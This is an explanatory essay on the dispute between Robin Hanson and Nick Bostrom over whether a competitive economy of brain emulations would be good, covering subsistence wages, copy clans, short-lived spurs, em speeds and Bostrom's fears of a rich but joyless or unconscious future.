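# Would a Competitive Economy of Brain Emulations Be a Good Future? The Dispute between Bostrom and Hanson

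## What is a brain-emulation economy, and why might its wages fall to subsistence?

A brain-emulation economy is a hypothetical future economy in which computer models of particular human brains do most of the work. A brain emulation, or "em" for short, would be accurate enough to think and act as the original person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Ems interest economists because software costs little to copy. A firm that wanted a thousand more lawyers could make that many copies of one em as soon as it had the hardware, and em lawyers' pay might then fall to a subsistence wage, which just covers the cost of running them.

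Two writers have done most to work out what such a world would be like. Robin Hanson, who coined "em", is an economist at George Mason University in Virginia and a former artificial intelligence researcher. He set out the basic argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), using the older word "upload". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition among uploads could produce a rich world with nobody in it to enjoy the riches. He returned to the subject in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book mostly about machine intelligence. Hanson then described the em world at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016), and a revised paperback, 18% longer, followed in June 2018. According to the book's website, being an em seems good to most ems.

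### Copying a brain without understanding it

*Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap by Anders Sandberg and his Oxford colleague Bostrom, is the standard account of the technology. It describes scanning a particular brain's structure in detail and building a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. To build this from the scan, researchers would need a mathematical model of how each type of brain cell responds to incoming signals, including how those signals change the cell's internal state and produce outgoing ones.

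People building an emulation would not need to know why the brain works. In 1994, Hanson compared the task to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who understands the programming language well can do without knowing how the program does its job.

An emulation also differs from a good imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make up an answer. An emulation would search for the memory itself and either find it or report that it was missing.

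The technology is far from emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500, for the first worm mapped, to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping a human brain, with about 86 billion neurons, would cost more than $8 trillion. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a software replica of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, walking and grooming in a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the replica cannot form memories, which an em would need to do to hold a job.

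If emulations of human brains do arrive, each em will be a file. Anyone with blank hardware and the necessary permission can load it, creating a second worker with the same memories and skills, whose experience diverges from then on. Training therefore has to happen only once. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gives the example of one em who trains as a lawyer and a billion copies who are all good lawyers.

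An em can also run at whatever speed somebody will pay for. Doubling the speed roughly doubles the hardware bill, and Hanson thinks this holds from about a millionth to a million times human speed. A manager with many subordinates might run fast, while the pilot of a supertanker might run slowly. Most ems would work and relax in virtual surroundings, which cost little compared with running the brain. Nearly all of an em's cost of living is therefore computing, which Hanson estimates is about half hardware rental and half energy and cooling.

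### From cheap copies to low wages

The argument about wages is a version of one Thomas Robert Malthus made in 1798, that population can grow faster than the resources that support it. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) gives the simplified form, in which resources grow linearly and population grows exponentially. Population therefore soon reaches the limit of what those resources can support, and poverty stops it from growing further. A society is in a Malthusian state when population growth has reduced its average income to about subsistence.

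Hanson's 1994 derivation starts with a single upload, a contract lawyer who is indifferent to whether there are more of her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. She might agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether it could earn enough for some minimum standard of living. If lawyers' wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan out of its wages, so nobody has to make a gift. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so lawyers who accept it keep making copies until the wage falls to the lowest level that one of them will work for. By then, most other lawyers have lost their jobs, and a large share of the profession consists of copies of one person.

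The wage would fall even if most uploads turned the offer down. Only a few need to accept, as long as there are enough of them that they can't conspire to keep their pay up.

To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose each copy of an em lawyer costs $100 a year to run, and 1,000 working copies each earn $300 a year. Keeping the lawyer's training current costs a total of $50,000 a year regardless of the number of copies, and the wage halves whenever that number quadruples.

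| Copies at work | Yearly wage | Running cost plus share of training | Gain per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $300 | $150 | $150 |
| 2,000 | $212 | $125 | $87 |
| 4,000 | $150 | $112.50 | $37.50 |
| 8,000 | $106 | $106 | about zero |

As long as the last column is positive, somebody gains by adding copies: the lender, the copy, or the original who takes a cut. The wage settles near $106, a little above the bare running cost. (Total pay meanwhile goes from $300,000 to about $850,000, but only because in this invented market the wage falls more slowly than the number of copies grows. For the economy as a whole, Hanson expects total wealth to rise while pay per worker falls.)

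If demand for lawyers were weaker, total pay could fall as well, but the wage would still end up close to the running cost.

In the last row, one more copy costs only $100 once the training is paid for, so at a wage of $106 anyone free to run another lawyer still gains $6. If everyone did so, the wage would fall to $100 and nobody would recover the cost of training. Hanson argued in 1994 that trained ems would sell much as software does, for more than the cost of one more copy, and that some families of copies would decide centrally how many of themselves to make. The formula he gave io9 accordingly has three parts: the cost of the hardware, the training cost divided by the number of copies, and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job.

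Hanson expects almost all wages to fall near subsistence, to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful mind tweaks (small deliberate changes to an em's mind) are available. This is a fairly loose standard, since even the $300 in the top row of the table would meet it.

Hanson grants that few people today would take a job at subsistence pay. Copying would reach what his 1994 essay calls a values limit when almost no capable upload thought another copy worth making at the going wage. It would reach a subsistence limit later, when a further cut in living standards would damage an upload's work so much that it could not afford even the lower standard. Hanson expects the population to grow past the values limit, because lenders would seek out the few people willing to work for the least, and those people's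 copies would soon outnumber everyone else's.

### Subsistence for an em and for a human

An em could subsist on wages far too low to keep a human alive. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, lists what a small robotic em's pay would have to cover: rent on a tiny body and a few cubic centimetres of space, occasional spare parts, a few watts of power, heat disposal, and a network connection. Ems might live on this without hunger or sickness, but that doesn't settle whether their lives would be good.

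Humans would therefore need something other than wages to live on. In Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first raise human wages by making the remaining human jobs more valuable, and later lower them by taking over those jobs. Bostrom similarly argues in his book, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17*, that owners of capital would become very wealthy, while people without capital would depend on charity or redistribution.

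The word "subsistence" can mislead in the human case too. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out on Econlib in 2009 that people at a Malthusian limit might be able to raise only two children each and still have plenty of art, science and virtual reality. Children would be expensive relative to everything else, so people who chose to have fewer could buy a great deal of entertainment instead.

### Why humans have escaped so far

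Malthus published shortly before incomes in the industrial countries began the long rise that seemed to refute him. Bostrom explains the rise by noting that people don't want as many children as they could have, and that they reproduce slowly. A couple can have at most about one child a year, and that child can't have children for about a decade and a half. Meanwhile, output has grown fast. Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum that the world economy doubles about every 15 years, compared with about every 900 years in the farming era.

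Hanson regards this as temporary. If a taste for large families passes from parents to children, the families that have it will eventually make up most of the population. His example is the Hutterites, an American religious group who averaged nine children per family for a century. The few centuries since industry began span only about a dozen generations, too few for evolution to have had this effect.

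Copies arrive adult and trained, so a population of uploads can grow without the delay of raising children, and Bostrom suggests it could double in days or less. A general reluctance to reproduce would not do much to keep wages up, because a few willing copiers would be enough to push them down. Rapid economic growth would not do much either. Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks, but he expects the number of ems to grow even faster, because factories would produce workers along with everything else. Bostrom adds that a welfare programme that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and left them free to copy would very quickly go bankrupt.

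### What would have to be true

In his 2016 review for Econlib, Caplan quotes the two conditions that *The Age of Em* attaches to its wage forecast: enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. The argument also assumes that nobody enforces a limit on the number of ems. Finally, uploads have to come first, as in the title of the 1994 essay, because nobody would need to hire ems if artificial intelligence did the same work for less.

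Bostrom distinguishes a multipolar scenario, in which many competing agents hold power and none can control the rest, from a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton might be a world government, a dictatorship, or even a moral code so widely shared that it enforces itself. The prediction of low wages applies to the multipolar case. A single country could ban copying or set a minimum wage, but Hanson told io9 that this would put the country at a competitive disadvantage and tempt employers to run hidden copies.

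The writer Wei Dai listed six ways society might avoid falling to subsistence in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to a series of Hanson's blog posts about the long-run future. Hanson answered some of them in the comments.

- A singleton controls population everywhere. *The Age of Em* concedes that strong global coordination could prevent mass copying, but holds that it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.
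- Strong defences allow nations or smaller communities to limit their own numbers and keep outsiders away. Hanson replied that this could keep the median income high in those places without keeping the global median high.
- Power depends on the right mix of people and machines, so nations that spend too much on raising people decline or change course. Hanson's whole reply was that Dai needed to learn more growth theory.
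- Economic growth never ends, because physics or the nature of value turns out to permit it. Hanson admitted that he could not prove otherwise, but thought present-day physics good enough to estimate a limit.
- Ideas that divert people from having children to spreading the ideas keep ahead of any evolved resistance. Hanson asked why having children couldn't be a good way to spread ideas.
- Disease, war, natural disaster or something stranger regularly cuts the population back. He gave no answer to this one.

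Dai had biological humans in mind, and some of these escapes look weaker for ems. An em population that doubles in days would recover from almost any disaster that left the factories standing. Ideas would be less able to discourage reproduction because, as Hanson argued in 1994, a copy inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child does. The singleton and the strong defences apply better to ems, because both involve someone preventing copying.

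Hanson also told Dai that his claims were mostly about median income, because he thought theory makes clearer predictions about medians than about means. Median income can be at subsistence even when mean income is well above it. One commenter imagined a world where one person has half the income and everyone else lives at subsistence, so the mean is about twice the median. An em economy could look similar, with the typical worker earning little more than the cost of its hardware and a few people owning that hardware.

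## How does The Age of Em expect emulations to live?

Besides the wage forecast, *The Age of Em* covers em cities, careers, marriages and religion. Hanson reaches most of his conclusions by the same method, which he explains in *Introduction*, the book's opening chapters. He assumes that one disruptive technology arrives, then applies standard theories from the physical and social sciences to work out what the world would look like. He tries not to be creative or contrarian, apart from asking an unusual question in unusual detail.

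The Age of Em makes a few simplifying assumptions. Ems are cheap and opaque. In a talk on the book, Hanson explains that people can switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it or change its speed, but don't know how to edit it. The book does allow a limited set of tweaks. Markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and nobody is in charge, so things can happen that nobody likes. Hanson describes the em era after its inhabitants have got used to it, because people in the middle of a transition are harder to predict.

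The opaqueness assumption probably matters most. Hanson told John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that ems would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans. If so, research on how people work, age and fall in love also applies to ems. Most of the book's psychology and sociology would lose its basis if engineers could rebuild em minds freely.

Hanson calls his conclusions educated and often weak guesses. He told Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he almost never combines several details to infer another. Most of his inferences therefore go directly from the starting assumptions and some finding about humans to a single feature of em life, so a reader can reject the forecast about swearing and still accept the one about cities. But low wages and fast growth each support several later conclusions.

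### Choosing whom to copy

Employers can always get another copy of the best worker, so competition gives most jobs to copies of the humans who are most productive in the em economy. The book estimates that there will be about 1,000 such humans. In his talk and in a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says a few hundred. Even 1,000 is only about one in ten million of the people alive to choose from, and he expects the typical em to be as able as an Olympic gold medallist or a head of state.

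Hanson infers the personalities of ems from the same premise. Productive people today tend to be smart, conscientious, married and religious, so he weakly predicts that ems will be too. He also expects them to be workaholics who love their jobs.

Hanson expects the first ems to be copied from people at the peak of their careers in professions with many customers, such as software engineering and law, because a company that has just spent billions on the technology will want workers it can rent out at once. These people would also have to be willing to undergo a scan that will probably destroy the brain. Once em jobs stop resembling human ones, employers will want younger and more flexible minds. Hanson sees great potential for ethical conflict when em firms ask parents for permission to destructively scan promising children. He told Horgan that he himself is already too old to have a chance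 of founding a successful line of copies.

Since each skill would have to be taught only once, firms could spend heavily on a few trainees. They would want the trainees to turn out very differently, because they would copy only the best, but they would want the copies to perform the same way every day. Most ems at any time would be near their most productive age, which Hanson puts between 50 years and a few centuries of experience.

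Pay would become more equal. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson argues that the most skilled ems can be as plentiful as any others, so most of the extra pay for being smarter or healthier disappears. Firms that now hire fewer lawyers because they are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

### Clans and teams

All the ems descended from one original human make up a copy clan. They share a personality and remember the same early life, so Hanson infers that they would trust each other more than families or identical twins do now. Such trust would let them pool money and bargain together, so he expects clans to handle finance, legal liability, politics and wage negotiations. A clan that has to pay for its members' misdeeds would also have a reason to police them.

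Clans would know a great deal about their members' futures, because older copies have already had the same career and perhaps married the same sort of person. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, makes up an example in which a copy of Elon Musk meets a copy of Taylor Swift. Musk looks up the record and finds that Swifts say yes to Musks 87.35% of the time. Once they are dating, a Council of Musks and a Council of Swifts advise them on the problems such couples usually have.

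Hanson is less sure how an em would feel about its own copies. He told Fitch that he had struggled with this because no present-day relationship is much like the one between copies. Copies might see each other as rivals. He expects clans to discourage this, possibly by stopping members from observing each other directly and giving them only a voice in the ear that offers advice.

Most of an em's companions would therefore be on its work team, whose members belong to different clans. Firms would often copy a whole team at once, and its members would then work, socialise and retire together.

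### Spurs and the working day

Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours in each day they experience, but their hardware must also be paid for while they rest. A spur, a copy made for a short task and then ended or retired, avoids most of the expense of rest. A continuing em needs 24 hours of running time to do 12 hours of work, while a spur that starts fresh and stops when the work is done needs only 12. The same work therefore costs half as much, or a third as much if the alternative is an em that works eight hours a day. Hanson likewise estimates that spurs reduce costs by a factor of two or three.

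The drawback is that nobody learns anything from the task, so spurs are no good for jobs in which workers gradually get to know their customers, tools and suppliers. They suit errands that nobody needs to remember, such as queuing at a government office. Hanson thinks spurs would do most em work and make up most of the em population at any moment.

Hanson derives the length of a spur from research on mental fatigue. In a passage Alexander quotes, he cites a finding that mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest. Workers therefore need breaks for about a tenth of the day, with not much more than an hour or two between them. For this reason, he expects many em tasks and many spurs to last about an hour.

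Spurs also make an em's memory a poor guide to how it spends its time. Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the past 20 years. Each day, a thousand copies of him did a two-hour job, and only one of them continued to the next day. Together the copies worked 2,000 hours a day and had perhaps 14 waking hours of leisure, so the plumber works more than 99% of the time. Hanson says such an em is misremembering, though it would know the truth if asked.

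All this requires ems who don't mind becoming spurs. Hanson compares being a spur to taking a drug before a party that will stop you remembering it. Towards the end of the evening, you could believe you were about to die, or you could think of tomorrow's person as yourself with a gap in memory. He predicts that ems will take the second attitude, but doesn't claim that it is philosophically correct. Ems who take it get more work and so are copied more, and this supports the forecast whether or not ending a spur harms it.

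Spurs would also have stranger uses. Suppose a president wants to start a war for reasons that must stay secret. The president and a doubtful citizen each put a spur into a sealed virtual room. The president's spur explains the reasons, and the citizen's spur sends out a single bit, yes or no, before both spurs end. The citizen never learns the secret, but learns whether a near-identical copy found it convincing.

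### Growth, speed and the length of the era

Because em factories make workers as well as machines, the economy's growth depends on how fast factories can make more factories and computers. Hanson notes that today's machine shops take about one to three months to duplicate their own machines. Some 3D printers can print half their own parts in three days, and if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks.

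Hanson also extrapolates from history. The forager economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000, and the industrial economy about every 15. Growth sped up by a factor of 250 and then by a factor of nearly 70. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own calculation, which Caplan quotes on Econlib, gives a week to a month, and Hanson assumes one month for the rest of the book. In the opening chapters he calls such predictions fantastic and says they come from poorly understood patterns in a few data points.

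The em population would reach many billions, and perhaps trillions, but the era might last only a year or two by the calendar. Hanson estimates this length from history as well. Each earlier era ended after the economy had doubled about seven to ten times, which would take less than a year at one doubling a month. He doesn't try to predict what would come next.

Hanson's best guess is that the typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so an era that lasts a year or two seems to it to last for millennia. He arrives at this speed by weighing the drawbacks of running faster against those of running slower. A human takes about a tenth of a second to react, and in that time a signal at the speed of light can travel 15,000 km and back. A faster em reacts sooner, so it has to be closer to other ems to avoid noticing a delay. If an em runs too slowly, its job changes soon after it finishes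 training. The following figures apply those assumptions to four speeds.

| Speed relative to a human | Greatest distance for a meeting without noticeable delay | How long one doubling of the economy feels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 1 month |
| 16 | about 940 km | 16 months |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 83 years |
| 1,000,000 | 15 metres | 83,000 years |

At 1,000 times human speed, an em can meet anyone within a large city, and the economy doubles about once in its working life. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that ems would need to retire after roughly that long. This em would find its world more stable than people find ours. But the choice of speed depends heavily on how fast the economy is estimated to grow. If it doubled every ten years, an em at 1,000 times human speed would experience 10,000 years per doubling, and could run far slower without its skills going out of date.

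Differences in speed would create a class system, in which faster ems have higher status and win more arguments. Ems would gather at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it, so that they could talk to each other. Giving every em one vote would work badly, because anyone could manufacture cheap slow voters, but Hanson thinks votes weighted by speed might be feasible. Ems at different speeds would also find it harder to share a culture, because by the time a slow em had heard about a new kind of music from a fast city, the fast ems would have moved on.

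### Hot cities and virtual comfort

Cities today stop growing partly because of traffic. This limit mostly goes away for ems, who can meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware. Fast ems also need to be within a few kilometres of each other, so they cluster. *Hanson's Predictions*, a post that reprints passages from five random pages of the book, includes the prediction that most ems might live in a handful of huge cities, or even in one, and that nations and cities would then merge.

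From outside, these cities would be hot and ugly. Computer racks would fill about half the volume, and pipes for cooling and transport the rest. Iced water would flow in, and hot air would rise into tall clouds overhead. Ordinary humans would live far away, mostly retired on their investments.

Ems would rarely travel far, because an hour's flight would feel like about 40 days to an em running at 1,000 times human speed. Space travel would be even less attractive. Hanson mentions a one-year trip to Mars, during which an economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold.

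The inhabitants would instead see virtual scenery, which costs so little that even an em on subsistence pay could have a beautiful body and a view over green boulevards, and never have to feel cold, grime or pain. Most jobs would be office jobs, and a worker who needed a physical body could borrow one. A body that felt natural to an em running at 1,000 times human speed would be about two millimetres tall. Hanson expects that ems usually couldn't afford virtual worlds with intelligent background characters, presumably because each character would need a mind of its own.

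### Retiring slowly

Hanson expects ems to become less flexible with experience, much as software gets harder to adapt with age and people lose some of their ability to learn while their knowledge grows. After about a century of work, perhaps more, ems could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to end or retire.

Ems can afford to retire because they cost less to run at slower speeds. In Alexander's example, an em costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed, it costs 10 cents a year. If the $10 earns 1% interest, the interest covers this cost, and the em can keep running indefinitely without spending its savings. However, it experiences only about one week every 20 years.

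At that speed, if the em era lasted two years, it would feel like less than 18 hours to Alexander's retiree. Hanson acknowledges that a slow em's lifespan depends on how stable em civilisation is, and a war could kill the retiree after what felt like only minutes of retirement.

The example is pessimistic about investment returns. Hanson expects human investments to double along with the economy, about once a month. If the retiree could get the same return, its $10 would earn another $10 every month, more than enough to run at normal speed. Thousands of copies could also pool their savings and let one, chosen at random, retire on the total while the others ended.

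In another respect it is optimistic. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that slowing an em down reduces the cost of computing but not of memory, because a slow brain has as much to store as a fast one. Once memory makes up most of the cost, halving the speed saves hardly anything. If storing the retiree's mind cost $1 a year, the retiree could not live on 10 cents a year, however slowly it ran.

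Hanson compares slow retirees to the ghosts of literature. They would be all around, but they would know little about current events, have little influence, and be rather preoccupied with the past. Working ems would mostly ignore them. Hanson told Fitch that people object much less to spurs when he says the spurs will retire to a slow speed instead of ending. He thinks this reassures people too much, since ems would see slowing down as a kind of failure.

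### Back to farmers' values

Hanson's forecast of em culture begins with the shift from foraging to farming. Foragers could mostly do what felt natural. Farming required hard and tedious work, obedience and acceptance of inequality, and Hanson thinks societies got people to behave this way through religion and strong pressure to conform. These pressures worked because poor people had good reason to fear the consequences of ignoring them. As industry made people richer, this fear weakened and they drifted back towards forager attitudes, placing more value on leisure, self-direction and tolerance.

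If wealth caused the drift, ems' near-subsistence wages should reverse it. Ems also have to behave in ways that would seem strange to a forager, so Hanson expects them to care more than we do about honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about leisure, travel and variety. He makes an exception for sex, where he expects them to stay closer to foragers.

This prediction depends on one of the longer chains of assumptions in the book. It assumes that wages will be low, that Hanson's theory of why values changed in the past is right, and that income matters rather than comfort. The last assumption is needed because ems would be poor without being hungry or ill. Hanson told Fitch that his account of the shift in values was "certainly questionable" but plausible enough. He has a second reason to predict that ems will be religious, which is that he expects employers to select productive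 people, who tend to be religious already.

### Hanson's own verdict

Some readers have taken Hanson for an advocate because of his tone. On Econlib, Caplan accused him of "sweet grapes", or trying to convince readers that they will like the future once they have it, however scary it sounds.

In the preface to the 2018 edition, reproduced in *Age of Em Paperback*, Hanson says that many people are disappointed that he doesn't declare more directly whether he loves or hates the em world. He fears that critics would then dismiss his analysis by claiming he had bent it to fit his values. He also sees little danger that people will neglect the question, because audiences have always raised it in his more than 100 talks on the book. At the end of one of those talks, he listed attractions, such as the absence of pain and disease, alongside drawbacks, such as subsistence wages and less democracy.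 He then told the audience that if they didn't like this future, they should change it.

The 2018 edition has 42% more citations than the original and adds sections called "Anthropomorphize", "Motivation", "Slavery", "Foom" (a nickname for a sudden, local explosion in machine intelligence) and "After Ems". When Hanson announced the edition, he estimated at least a 5% chance that something like ems would be the first human-level machine intelligence and that his analysis of what followed would be mostly right.

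*The Age of Em* has a chapter on evaluation, in which Hanson finds that the em world does well by several common standards. He ends by asking readers to try hard to see that world from its residents' point of view before disowning them. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to Alexander's review, Hanson presents himself as an expert on what would happen if cheap ems arrived, but claims less expertise on how likely that is or how valuable the resulting civilisation would be. He adds that it is quite reasonable to worry about what we would lose.

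## What did Superintelligence fear from the same kind of economy?

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom starts from much the same economy as Hanson, whom he credits with the pioneering work on it. Regulation is light, property rights are strong, and cheap digital minds arrive fairly quickly. He says in a note that he chose this case because it is the easiest to analyse with standard economics, and that it isn't necessarily the most likely or desirable. His digital minds include artificial intelligence built from scratch as well as ems, so his argument is partly about ems and partly about whatever replaces them.

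### Humans living on savings

Bostrom compares human workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful, but cars and tractors later replaced them. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. It has since recovered to nearly 10 million, because richer Americans enjoy riding. Some people might likewise keep their jobs because customers prefer a human singer or a human leader. The rest would need a source of income other than work.

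Unlike horses, humans own capital. About 30% of the world's income goes to owners of capital and the rest to workers. If machines that counted as capital did all the work, nearly all income would go to owners, and even a tiny investment made beforehand could grow into a fortune. Bostrom also calculates that supporting everyone could become cheap. Paying 7 billion people $90,000 a year would have cost ten times the world's output when he wrote. After two more centuries of growth at the twentieth century's pace, it would cost about 3% of output, and machine intelligence might bring that much growth far sooner.

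Bostrom argues that population growth could bring back poverty. He imagines communities that start with different amounts of property. Some spend everything and become destitute. Others invest but have as many children as they can, until their members are so poor that deaths almost match births. A third group has fewer children than its growing capital would support, so its wealth per person rises. If governments keep taxing the careful communities to rescue the rest, everyone ends up near subsistence. If they don't, the biggest savers, whom Bostrom pictures as misers who "own half the city and live under a bridge", eventually own most of the economy.

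Bostrom suggests that in a Malthusian state, most biological humans might be idle and very poor, living on a little income from savings or the government. They might not work because the extra food they would need could cost more than they earned. In his example, staying alive costs $1 a day, a person's savings bring in 90 cents, and competition from machines has cut the wage to 1 cent an hour. Ten hours of work would earn the missing 10 cents, but if each hour also burns 2 cents' worth of extra food, the worker spends 20 cents to earn 10 and ends up worse off. The population therefore settles at a level where income from savings alone covers the cost of living and nobody works.

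Anti-ageing medicines and virtual realities would exist, but these people might not be able to afford them. To cut their living costs, they might take drugs that stunt their growth and slow their metabolism. At the extreme, Bostrom imagines barely conscious brains in vats, slowly saving up to pay a robot technician to clone them. Uploading would be cheaper still, but an em might not be legally entitled to collect a pension.

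Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, accepted in *Superintelligence 18* (2015) that this might happen but didn't find it especially likely. Bostrom had pointed out that biological humans would do well if they had some capital, kept most of it from being stolen or tricked out of them, and didn't multiply too much. Grace thought the risks of theft and overpopulation were not so large. Her notes for the previous week, *Superintelligence 17*, include the idea that the government could meet the need for capital by giving every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at 18, with a temporary ban on selling it.

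Grace seems right about population, at least for the em era, because Hanson expects that era to last only a year or two, which is too short for population growth to make biological humans poor. The risk of theft is harder to dismiss. Bostrom cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who points out that if digital society runs a thousand times faster than human society, a person who hopes to live another 50 years is relying on it to respect human property through 50,000 years of its own history. Even if each of those years carried only a 0.01% risk of a catastrophic war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would be less than 1%.

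*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that humans could lose out without any upheaval, even if they owned all the capital at the start. It compares them to the landed aristocracy, who owned almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution. Bostrom gives a reason to expect something similar. An investor who is both rich and highly skilled can earn more than one who is only rich, so machines might get better returns than humans and end up owning nearly everything. He adds that a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy can still be a growing amount of wealth. The comparison with aristocrats is therefore a better argument that humans would lose power than that they would become poor.

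### The machines that do the work

Bostrom then considers how the machines themselves would fare. This wouldn't matter if they were like steam engines, but if they are conscious, or matter morally for some other reason, their welfare could be the most important thing about the outcome, because there might be vastly more of them than of us. On this view, a world in which every human was rich could still be terrible. The same reasoning limits how much human poverty counts. A 2014 review of *Superintelligence* on the Bayesian Investor Blog says it is scary that many humans might lack the resources to survive, but that this would not waste the future the way extinction would.

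Bostrom thinks that at subsistence pay, it would make little material difference whether a worker was free or a slave, and many ems might live for only one subjective day. Their happiness would depend on their owners, who could adjust an em's hedonic tone (how pleasant or unpleasant its experience feels) and would choose the setting that got the most work done. Later artificial minds might not feel pleasure or pain at all, if some other system motivated them better. As minds handed over more of their thinking to specialised modules, consciousness might disappear too. Bostrom had warned of such a rich but empty world in 2004, and in the book he calls it "A Disneyland without children."

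An unhappy workforce is mainly a danger of the em era, while an unconscious one is mainly a danger of the period after it. Bostrom expects the era of human-like ems to be very brief, because fast ems would do the research that produced a superior artificial intelligence. The Bayesian Investor review expects little harm from competition among ems. It argues that if ems and artificial intelligence are close enough in time for us to influence which comes first, the interval between them will be too short for competition to drive out many human traits. But if Hanson is right about em speeds, a typical em would experience a thousand years or more in a calendar year, which leaves a lot of time for selection.

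### Can we trust evolution?

One might reply that competition has served us well so far. It turned simple replicating molecules into creatures with language and reason, who went on to invent medicine and music. In his 2004 essay, Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian view" for the belief that evolution's record gives us good reason to expect it to keep leading somewhere desirable, whether it works through genes, culture or technology. The name comes from the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide*, who insists that all is for the best.

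Bostrom's first objection is that any observer would find a record like ours. Suppose life has begun on a million planets. Intelligent observers might evolve on nearly all of them, or on only a thousand because life dies out first on the rest. Either way, all observers who look back find an unbroken history leading from simple life to minds like their own. Finding such a history on Earth therefore doesn't tell us whether intelligent life was likely or very unlikely to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, in which the conditions needed for anyone to collect evidence also determine what the evidence looks like.

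The argument shows only that our progress may have been luck. It also assumes that there are enough planets for observers to exist somewhere even if such progress takes luck. Bostrom grants that a more careful study of evolutionary history might avoid the problem. In 2004, he wrote that life's long success on Earth gives no support at all to optimism about life's chances, but in 2014 he wrote, slightly more cautiously, that it may give scant support.

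The selection effect also applies only to what had to happen for observers to exist. People in 1700 could already wonder about their origins, so observers didn't depend on the gains in wealth and lifespan since then. The selection effect therefore can't explain away those gains, which are part of the Panglossian case.

Bostrom's other objection does apply to ems, and it takes up most of the 2004 essay. Even if past progress was inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last. A trait spreads because it helps its bearers reproduce in particular surroundings, and it can stop helping when the surroundings change. Bostrom's example is play, which mainly lets young animals practise skills they will need later. Ems can begin life as skilled adults, so they may need it less. Other things we value may have evolved to show off qualities that are hard to fake, and these displays may also become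 less useful. Lenders already look at bank statements rather than expensive watches, and an employer might be able to have an em's mind inspected directly.

Bostrom's argument doesn't show that play or music would disappear. He says it is hard to rule out that what we value might stay useful, perhaps as a signal. But he argues that past usefulness is weak evidence of future usefulness when reproduction, work and communication have all changed.

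He also rejects the idea that whatever wins a competition deserves to win. If a plague killed every mammal, Bostrom writes, that would prove the germ was fitter, but it wouldn't be a good outcome. In the later book he adds that the enormous suffering in nature and human history is hard to reconcile with the belief that evolution is reliably benign. He suspects that people who admire evolution often judge it as they would a nature documentary, when they should ask what kind of future would be good to live in.

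### How firmly does Bostrom hold this?

Bostrom presents these bad outcomes as possible and doesn't predict that any of them will happen. He says so in the 2004 essay, where he aims only to replace confidence in evolution with agnosticism. In the *Superintelligence* section *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, he suggests that anxious or sullen workers might be the most productive, and then describes a worker on a treadmill with decades of painful effort ahead. After each passage, he says he is claiming only that we don't know things won't be like this.

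He then gives the optimistic case, pointing, like Hanson, to the absence of sickness and the beauty of virtual surroundings. If people work best when they are joyfully eager, which he says seems perfectly possible, the em era could be "quite paradisiacal".

In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Alexander argues that Malthusian competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, *necessarily* strips away everything that isn't directly productive. He notes that Bostrom "hedges a lot", but has the feeling that Bostrom agrees with him. Bostrom doesn't go that far. The Bayesian Investor review probably describes the chapter better when it says that Bostrom focuses more on evaluating risks than on predicting the most probable outcomes.

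Bostrom writes without qualification that wages fall once labour can be cheaply copied, and that in an unregulated market the owners of capital would choose how ems feel. He is unsure which feelings and kinds of mind would be most productive, so he does not know what the owners would choose, but he warns that the wrong choice could be disastrous.

An argument like this is hard to refute with a forecast. Even if Hanson is right that most ems would probably find their lives worth living, a small chance of misery on that scale could still be a good reason to worry. But the argument is incomplete, because nobody knows whether a world government, or a world that never developed ems, would turn out well. We would need at least rough probabilities to decide between these futures, and Bostrom doesn't give any for the outcomes he describes.

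### Misery, waste and permanence

Bostrom worried that an em economy might be bad in itself, that it might remove the chance of something much better, and that nobody might be able to correct it.

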